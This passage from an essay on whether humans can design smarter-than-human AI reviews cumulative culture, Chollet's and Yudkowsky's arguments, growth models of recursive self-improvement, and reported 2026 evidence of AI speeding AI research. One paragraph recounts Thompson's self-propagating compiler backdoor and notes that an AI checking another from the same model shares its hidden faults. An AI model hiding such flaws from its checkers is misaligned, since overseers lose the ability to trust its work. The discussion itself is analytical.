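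*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examines the scores of 1,187 children in and around Louisville, Kentucky, who took intelligence tests at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about three points a decade. If only *g* had risen, each of the 11 subtests should have improved in proportion to how closely it is related to *g*, but eight did not. Vocabulary scores, for example, rose by about three points a decade less than their relation to *g* would predict, while scores on a test of copying symbols quickly rose by about three points a decade more.

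Some psychologists call such gains "hollow," meaning that people have become better at particular subtests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reply that *g* is a statistical summary, not intelligence itself, and that nobody dismisses the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury because it affects some abilities more than others. This is reasonable if intelligence means the ability to reach goals across a wide range of problems, since most of the subtests improved. The true gain is still probably much less than 30 points, and we can't tell from data that end in 1999 whether it has lasted.

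The sceptics can avoid the dispute over scores by talking about brains instead. Giangrande and colleagues note that genetic change between generations is too small to explain the Flynn effect. The children of 1999 were therefore born with much the same brains as their great-grandparents, and in that sense humans are not getting smarter. But people with those same brains have gone from stone tools to computers, so the premise does not show that designers cannot become more capable.

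### The same brains with better methods

Each generation inherits knowledge and tools and adds a little to them, a process anthropologists call cumulative culture. In a paper on self-improving AI, John Storrs Hall describes human creativity as "the tiniest sliver". People mostly copy what others have worked out, and the occasional new idea is just enough to increase the stock of knowledge over the centuries.

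The history of calculating π shows how much this can achieve, because anyone can compare the results.

| Date | Calculated by | Correct decimal places | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 BC | Archimedes | 2 | Polygons with 96 sides |
| By 1610 | Ludolph van Ceulen | 35 | Polygons with 2<sup>62</sup> sides |
| 1706 | John Machin | 100 | A formula using infinite series |
| 1873 | William Shanks | 527 | Machin's formula |
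| 1949 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | 2,037 | Machin's formula |

Archimedes drew one polygon just inside a circle and another just outside it. He could calculate the perimeter of each polygon, and the circle's circumference had to lie between the two. Doubling the number of sides cuts the error to about a quarter, but it requires calculating another square root. Van Ceulen used essentially the same method nearly 1,900 years later and spent much of his life on it.

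Machin had something better to start from. In 1671 James Gregory had found a series for the arctangent, the angle whose tangent is *x*:

arctan *x* = *x* − *x*<sup>3</sup>/3 + *x*<sup>5</sup>/5 − *x*<sup>7</sup>/7 + …

The smaller *x* is, the faster the terms shrink, so Machin found a way to write π using two small values:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239).

To match van Ceulen's 35 decimal places, you need 25 terms of the first series and 7 of the second. A careful student could do that by hand in a day or two. The student would not need to be cleverer than van Ceulen, or even able to discover the formula. ENIAC later used the same formula to calculate 2,037 places in 70 hours, and modern programs have calculated more than 100 trillion.

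π is an unusually easy case because everybody agrees on what counts as a better answer, and this limits what the example can show about designing minds. It still shows that the limit on what people can do can rise even if their brains don't improve.

But knowledge does not accumulate automatically. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet according to Hall their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. (He took this from a 1992 book and warned that its information on Neanderthals was already out of date.) He also says chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. So time and numbers cannot make up for every missing ability, and humans might lack an ability needed to design a better mind. If so, we would expect AI progress to stall well below human level, but machines have kept passing people at one task after another.

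### Chollet on brains and civilisation

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* is based on cumulative culture. In his view, human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, mathematics, computers and other people. He describes a clever person raised in the jungle as "but a hairless ape". A scientist's breakthrough depends on so much earlier work that the scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the process than one transistor does to a chip.

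Chollet then makes a claim that sounds much like premise 2. In a passage that Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes, he says that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself. He calls this purely empirical, because billions of people have lived and none of them has done it. But he goes on to say that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, over a very long time and with the help of countless people. A sceptic who relies on the essay therefore has to give up the conclusion that humans cannot make a machine smarter than themselves. Chollet's target is the intelligence explosion. He expects superhuman AIs to be no more able than we are to build something greater than themselves on their own, and to contribute to civilisation's progress as people do. (He also says that this progress is linear, which is a separate claim about its speed.)

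The argument from billions of failures is weak. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out that it would count against every unsolved problem, since nobody has solved any of those either. Crivello compares it to saying that no human can run 100 metres in under ten seconds because nobody ever has, which was true until someone did it. (Crivello names Usain Bolt, but Jim Hines had done it by 1968.)

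Past failures are some evidence that the next attempt will fail, if people have really tried. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*N* + 2) after *N* failures and no successes, which is about one in a billion after a billion failures and one in five after three. Nearly all of the billions of people Chollet counts never tried to design a mind, and nobody had an electronic computer to try it with before the 1940s, so there have been far fewer serious attempts than brains. If civilisation is the real designer, as Chollet says, there has been only one attempt and it is still going on.

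Chollet also argues that circumstances hold people back more than their brains do. Otherwise, he says, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power and solve the major outstanding problems. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, and Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Judging what is possible from that range is like concluding that nobody can reach the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. No human could have reinvented the whole art of Go alone and then beaten the best masters, as AlphaGo Zero did in three days.

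### Do many brains add up to a greater one?

Even if only civilisation as a whole can build a superhuman AI, Yudkowsky doubts that a single AI would have to equal civilisation to build the next one, because groups of people combine their abilities poorly. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess against thousands of people on the internet. They discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters, and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves. He was somewhat more talented and practised than his opponents, but together they had thousands of times as much brain matter. They probably lost because speech and writing carry so little information between brains.

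In Crivello's more extreme example, 1.2 million people controlled a single game of Pokémon by typing commands at the same time. They took 394 hours to finish the game, which one child can complete in about 25.

Both examples involve especially bad ways of working together. Kasparov's opponents also did better than the result suggests. They played far above the level of most voters, and Kasparov, who had been reading their forum, said he had never put so much effort into a game. A vote gives the best player's idea no more weight than anyone else's, whereas science can keep the best idea and discard the rest. Once Machin had found his formula, everyone could use it. Crivello concludes that civilisation moves about as fast as its fastest member, which is roughly right wherever other people can tell that this member has succeeded.

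Yudkowsky has a better argument than the chess match. Chollet's claim that no single AI could quickly build a better one depends on the premise that a single agent can't get much further on a problem once civilisation has put great effort into it. Go is a counterexample. Players had spent centuries building a tradition of recorded games and of masters teaching children, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without seeing a single human game. It wasn't really working alone, because it inherited its chips and learning methods from civilisation, but a later AI would inherit those too.

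Knowledge is also much easier to transfer between machines than between people. As knowledge grows, each new researcher has to study longer and specialise more narrowly before adding anything. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to start over, because nobody can copy and paste knowledge into a brain. Engineers can turn one trained software system into a thousand in the time it takes to copy its files.

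### A machine that works like a scientific community

Hall uses this difference to argue that a machine of human ability would be enough. He asks whether there is a level of intelligence at which a learner can keep improving itself without limit. Individual people may fall short of it because they forget things, take in new knowledge slowly, get set in their ways and die. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. He concludes that people who can make a machine as intelligent as themselves can also make one that does the work of the whole community.

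He treats this as separate from whether people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, because building one would not imply that either the people or the machine could keep improving forever. The weaker half of his conclusion is enough to answer the sceptics' argument. A machine that did the work of a scientific community would be more capable than any individual, even if each of its parts were no cleverer than a good researcher.

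If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours of the search for the Navier–Stokes solution, they worked 880,000 hours in total. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. An hour of an agent's work may not equal an hour of a mathematician's, but the comparison shows how quickly a company can assemble something the size of a research field.

Hall says science succeeds partly because its members have different biases. Each learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and many favour the wrong ones. The community tries many biases and eventually finds one that fits the facts, often thanks to a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Ten thousand copies of one model, though, may all favour the same wrong explanation. OpenAI's staff reduced this problem by telling some groups of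 agents to prove the opposite of what others were trying to prove, but agents with different instructions can still share blind spots.

Hall did not expect runaway improvement soon after the first human-level machine. He thought it would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and that the earliest human-level machines would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. He was wrong about the order, since AI systems became good programmers early. This matters because designers make better AI systems by programming.

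### From compilers to AI assistants

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science speeds up because people use its results to do more science. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers.

Compilers are an early example in software. A compiler translates a program that people can easily read into instructions a processor can carry out. It lets a programmer add two numbers and divide the sum by another with one line that looks like ordinary algebra, instead of separate instructions to fetch the first number, add the second, divide by the third and store the answer. IBM's Fortran compiler of 1957 cut the number of statements programmers had to write by a factor of about 20. Programmers soon began to write compilers in the same languages those compilers translate, so they could use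 each version to build the next.

A compiler that makes programs faster is a simple example of a tool that can help improve itself. When it compiles its own code, the result is a faster compiler. But compiling the same code again with the faster version produces the same compiler, because a compiler's speed does not affect which improvements it can find. The improvement then stops until people add new ideas.

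AI assistants help with more of the work, including the ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day. They said that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. However, Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that the average covers only those who reported a net saving, so the figure for all scientists may be lower.

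In the same survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Peter Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

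These are the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells AI, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlogs and the checking, and OpenAI's data are consistent with its findings. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise.

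Slow testing can cancel most of the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose experiments take up half of a project's time. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Even if the rest took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) accordingly names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

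Faster thinking can still help researchers choose better tests. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a problem of selecting ideas before they reach the laboratory. Each simulation or round of AI reasoning costs money, so researchers should spend it on ideas that are plausible, cheap to examine and likely to reduce uncertainty. A system that throws out nine in ten bad hypotheses can make a slow laboratory much more productive, provided it rarely throws out good ones.

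A program can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a new protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Peter Hall that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. AI research is closer to mathematics because most of its experiments run on computers. AI designers can therefore use their own tools to speed up both their thinking and much of their testing, although large training runs still take time and money.

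### Steps that nobody can check

Inherited knowledge helps only if the people who inherit it can understand each step or check that it works. Shanks published 707 decimal places of π in 1873, but a mistake had made every digit after the 527th unreliable. Nobody repeated the calculation for about 70 years, so anyone who used the later digits in that time would have relied on an error. D. F. Ferguson exposed the discrepancy in the 1940s, when his own digits stopped matching Shanks's.

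Errors matter more as a design takes more steps. If it takes 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the design has only a 37% chance of having no mistakes. If a check catches nine errors in ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Designers can therefore go far beyond what any one of them could work out alone, but only if they have good checks.

People can check that a machine works without understanding how. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. They could not have recognised it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. But they could have felt the cold air from the finished machine. People today can likewise keep and build on a machine designed by AI if it does something they can measure.

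Only part of premise 2 survives, and it sets a condition on progress rather than a fixed limit. People can keep improving their designs as long as they can understand the next step or tell whether it worked. Where they can do neither, more people, better tools and another century of work may only add mistakes. The sceptics' case therefore depends on premise 4, the missing test, rather than on whether human brains are improving.

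Inherited tools can even hide their own faults. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described a compiler altered to add a secret way in to any login program it translates. When it translates a new compiler, it inserts the same alteration there. Programmers could read every line of the new compiler's code and find nothing wrong, because the fault comes from the old one. They can expose it by also building the new compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results, but only if the unrelated compiler does not have the same fault. A designer who uses one AI system to check another's work has the same problem when both come from the same model.

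## Does each step up in intelligence get harder faster than designers improve?

People could build a machine smarter than themselves, but that machine might find the next step too hard. This would stop Good's intelligence explosion, but it would not support the sceptics' argument, which denies that people can build even the first machine. Whether progress stalls depends on how fast the steps get harder and how much better each new machine is at designing the next.

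### Naam's calculation

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam suggests that designing minds may be like modeling molecules, where the work grows faster than the size of the problem. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still cannot model most molecules exactly. Even the fastest approximate methods take about four times as long when the problem doubles in size.

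In an earlier version of his post, quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, he wrote, this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

To check that figure, suppose the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, a mind of level *I* has a difficulty of *I*<sup>2</sup>, and a designer twice as intelligent can handle twice the difficulty. The team built the AI, which has a difficulty of 4, so the team can handle 4 and the AI can handle 8. The AI's successor therefore reaches level √8, or 2.83. That machine builds one of level 3.36, the next reaches 3.67, and the levels approach 4. The successor would reach only √2, or 1.41, about 70% of the AI's level, if the team could handle a difficulty of only 1, but such a team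 could not have built the AI.

The current version of Naam's post is consistent with this. The successor is now 40% more intelligent than the AI, the next machine gains 19%, and the series levels off at double the AI's intelligence. His follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, includes a graph based on the assumption that a designer of level 1 can build a machine of level 2. Gwern adds that the 70% figure could not be literally right anyway, because an AI can copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort.

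The same rule gives different results when difficulty grows faster or more slowly. In each row below, a level-1 team has built a level-2 machine.

| Difficulty of level *I* | First machine | Second | Third | Fifth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I*<sup>0.8</sup> | 2 | 4.8 | 14 | 295 | None |
| *I* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | None |
| *I*<sup>1.1</sup> | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 18 | 2,048 |
| *I*<sup>1.5</sup> | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8 |
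| *I*<sup>2</sup> | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| *I*<sup>3</sup> | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam is right that in this model the runaway stops if difficulty grows even slightly faster than intelligence. But progress can level off far above the human level. Level 4 is four times the intelligence of the entire team, and an exponent of 1.1 allows more than 2,000 times the team's intelligence. Naam's better objection is that the first smarter-than-human AI will not match the combined intelligence of everyone who contributed to it, including the people who developed its chips. Such a machine would start below level 2, and he expects the organisations that build AI to employ it rather than be replaced by it.

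The limits in the table also assume that every designer spends the same amount of time and computing on its successor. Gwern objects that a capable agent can get more of both. Suppose the team took one year to build the level 2 machine. With quadratic difficulty, that machine needs two years to build one of level 4, which needs four years to build one of level 8. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but the doublings never stop. Intelligence rises by an average of one level a year. The ceiling at level 4 applies only if each designer is limited to one year of work.

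Even with diminishing returns, more intelligence can have large effects. A mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Gwern suspects that each extra neuron helped less than the one before, but humans still went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction. Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. By Gwern's calculation, a chess program with an expected score of 94% per game against the world champion would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

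Nobody has measured the exponent for intelligence. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have measured how much harder research gets in some fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found that research productivity in the whole United States economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

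Their chip figures help to explain Naam's example of Intel. The company has tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors working on better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop has produced steady doublings but no explosion. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 15% per doubling. Better chips made engineers more productive, but the industry still had to hire more of them. If an AI could do the engineers' work, better chips would let the company run more copies of it. Intel's history is therefore good evidence that chip design gets harder, but weak evidence about what happens when the product can replace its designers.

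In his 2017 essay, Chollet makes the broader claim that science as a whole improves itself but still advances only linearly. He says the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers get exponentially faster, yet mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. He gives three causes: the early researchers in a field solve the easy problems, large fields are hard to coordinate, and newcomers need ever longer training. The last two apply much less to software, since a company can copy a trained system. The example of mathematics is also much less convincing now, given what AI systems proved in 2026.

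Whether progress counts as linear can depend on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess as an example. Measured in Elo points, chess programs have improved roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. A program that gains 50 points every year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Neither scale is obviously the right way to measure progress.

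In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will get more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow stage can hold back an entire process, that chips and energy have physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. Ord's point partly weakens the last argument, since some of those gains may be exponential on another scale. But changing the scale does not show that a better chess program, or a better AI in general, speeds up research. Thorstad's other arguments concern how far and how fast self-improvement can go, and the limits they describe would not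 prevent people from building a machine somewhat smarter than themselves.

The writer Ted Chiang also puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in The New Yorker, he compares their reasoning to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from a definition of God. Defining a machine that designs smarter machines does not show that one is possible. One of his examples is a compiler that compiles itself, which improves only once.

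Chiang accepts that civilisation as a whole improves itself, using mental tools such as Arabic numerals as well as physical ones, but he thinks this takes a great many people. He says only one person in several thousand can get a PhD in physics, so it might take several thousand human-level AIs to get one that can. This assumes that AIs differ from one another as people do. Copies of one trained model have the same abilities, so if one can do a physicist's work, thousands can. The compiler is a better example of self-improvement that stalls.

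### When would progress speed up?

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption that Good's argument depends on. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If every machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, 50 generations multiply intelligence by 117. If the gain instead halves with each generation, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above that of the original designers.

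Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in design ability between people lead to large differences in what they design. He contrasted Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing comparable. The contrast exaggerates the effect of ability, since Turing had training and colleagues that most people lack. It also does not show how quickly the problems get harder above Turing's level.

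Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment: how much additional thinking does a machine get when it spends its thinking on acquiring larger or faster hardware or on designing better minds? One piece of evidence he considers is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, which suggests that the benefits of larger brains kept outweighing the drawbacks. But natural selection did not become a better designer as brains grew, so this is evidence about how hard the steps are, not about how much each step helps with the next.

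Recent work often uses an equation to combine the two effects. If *A* is a machine's capability, its rate of growth is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>,

where *k* is a constant and *r* shows how strongly capability affects its own growth.

| Exponent *r* | Growth of *A* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | As the square root of time | 4 times as long |
| 0 | Linear | 2 times as long |
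| 0.5 | As the square of time | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 1.5 | Infinite at a finite date | 0.7 times as long |
| 2 | Infinite at a finite date | Half as long |

Naam's quadratic difficulty gives the second row if designers can take as long as they need. When the exponent is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but capability still eventually passes any given level unless something else stops it.

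Ord explains how the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model can produce an exponent above 1. In the model, knowledge grows at the rate δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>, where *A* is the level of knowledge, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The number λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that researchers get in each other's way. The number β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially.

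Suppose that AIs do the research and that *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The exponent on *A* then becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Progress can therefore accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of useful researchers grows fast enough.

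For chips, a 15% increase in researchers per doubling corresponds to a β of about 0.2. If AIs did all the work, twice the density allowed twice as many AIs, and none of them duplicated another's work, the exponent would be 1.8, and each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. Real chips could not follow this pattern for long, because companies also have to build factories and the machines that go into them.

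Software can improve without new factories, so the research group Forethought has studied it separately. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Efficiency has probably grown faster, which in Jones's model with steady growth means λ is greater than β. In that case, once AIs could do all the research, progress could keep accelerating even on a fixed supply of chips, and much more advanced systems might appear within months. However, the estimate measures research effort by the number of human researchers, who also had more computing power for experiments each year. If much of the efficiency growth came from that added computing power, the estimate overstates what AIs could do without such increases.

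Ord argues that these equations make infinite growth look too easy because they ignore how long each turn of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In one of his examples, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs design chips, and each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the AIs. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But the later doublings would each have to take less than a second.

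If no round of improvement can take less than a month, the doublings speed up only until they come monthly, after which capability grows exponentially, by about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks a minimum time is very likely. A system can rewrite the program around a language model in seconds, but better pretraining methods may take months, and replacing the machines that print chips may take decades. The quickest changes affect only a small part of the system, so they will probably run out soon if nothing else improves.

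Ord also expects capability to level off eventually, possibly well before it reaches any ultimate limit. One of his reasons, which concerns premise 4, is that much recent progress depends on answers that a program can check, so even a system with unlimited computing power might plateau on tasks that have no such check. But growth could be dangerous without being infinite or even following a different curve. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as people would have made in a decade without it.

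### Evidence from inside the laboratories

In late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers published evidence about whether AI was already speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

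Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

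METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check these judgements properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models were approaching the top scores on many of these benchmarks. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

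The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was getting the same benefit a year later. If so, its coding agents need not have caused the speed-up. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The delay might also help explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other companies, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would then be in the baseline.

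A new training method would speed up progress once, while AI that helped with research would keep speeding it up as the AI improved. A single year of data cannot reliably tell these apart, particularly when changes in the benchmarks can also affect the slope. Ord similarly argues that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from the returns over a limited period without assuming the shape of the rest of the curve.

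Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, given in a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Kwa, is that work other than coding limits the gain, as slow experiments do in science. If that work takes up half of an engineer's time, even instant coding can only double output. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work also became faster or that engineers were writing code they would not previously have thought worth the effort. One participant in the discussion described the second possibility, in which staff test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

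Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase the total research effort, and the effort has to produce better AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power has not stopped progress yet, but it could later. He adds that if AI did not cause the acceleration, the third stage must be stronger than expected, since the same effort produced more progress. He raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately and thinks one is far from inevitable.

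In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounded, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on the stages continuing to reinforce each other, which the data cannot yet establish. Cotra also judged that Anthropic had already passed the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

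Google DeepMind's public statements differ on how much AI is speeding up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported that the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

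The two statements may refer to different periods or use the term differently. Both could also be true if AI did a growing share of the research while the remaining problems got harder at about the same rate. The index would then stay steady and show neither change, because it measures the speed of the whole process, not what would have happened without AI.

### What OpenAI's loss data measure

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the perplexity of the company's models, measured before any reinforcement learning, and proposed that developers use perplexity for shared safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text by converting its training loss into a number of equally likely options. An average loss of 2 bits per word, for example, is a perplexity of 4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*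 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that releasing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Diminishing returns would have slowed the decline.

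gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the data may show a backlog of improvements arriving at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Six months at the new rate reduce the loss by as much as three and a half years at the old one, so two delayed years would not be enough if they had brought progress at the old average rate. But that average includes the period when pretraining had stalled, so it probably understates what the research would have achieved without the delay. The loss figures alone cannot show how much of the recent progress AI contributed.

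A lower loss also does not translate directly into greater ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

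The reverse can also happen. A sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss did not produce a sevenfold acceleration in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December about why the loss departs from its earlier trend while two capability indices do not. In the note, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, but it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

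### Can better judgement stretch the same computing power?

AI researchers who run out of computing power for experiments can still make progress by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* measures this ability. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the ability carries over to real research, a fixed supply of chips would hold progress back less than one would expect from headcounts and chip counts, which would strengthen the second of Davidson's stages.

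The result does not yet show that AI research speeds itself up, because the test is small and people chose its research problems. A laboratory also has to choose which problems to work on and judge whether a method that succeeds in small experiments will work in a full training run. A full run can take months, and choosing it well does not shorten it.
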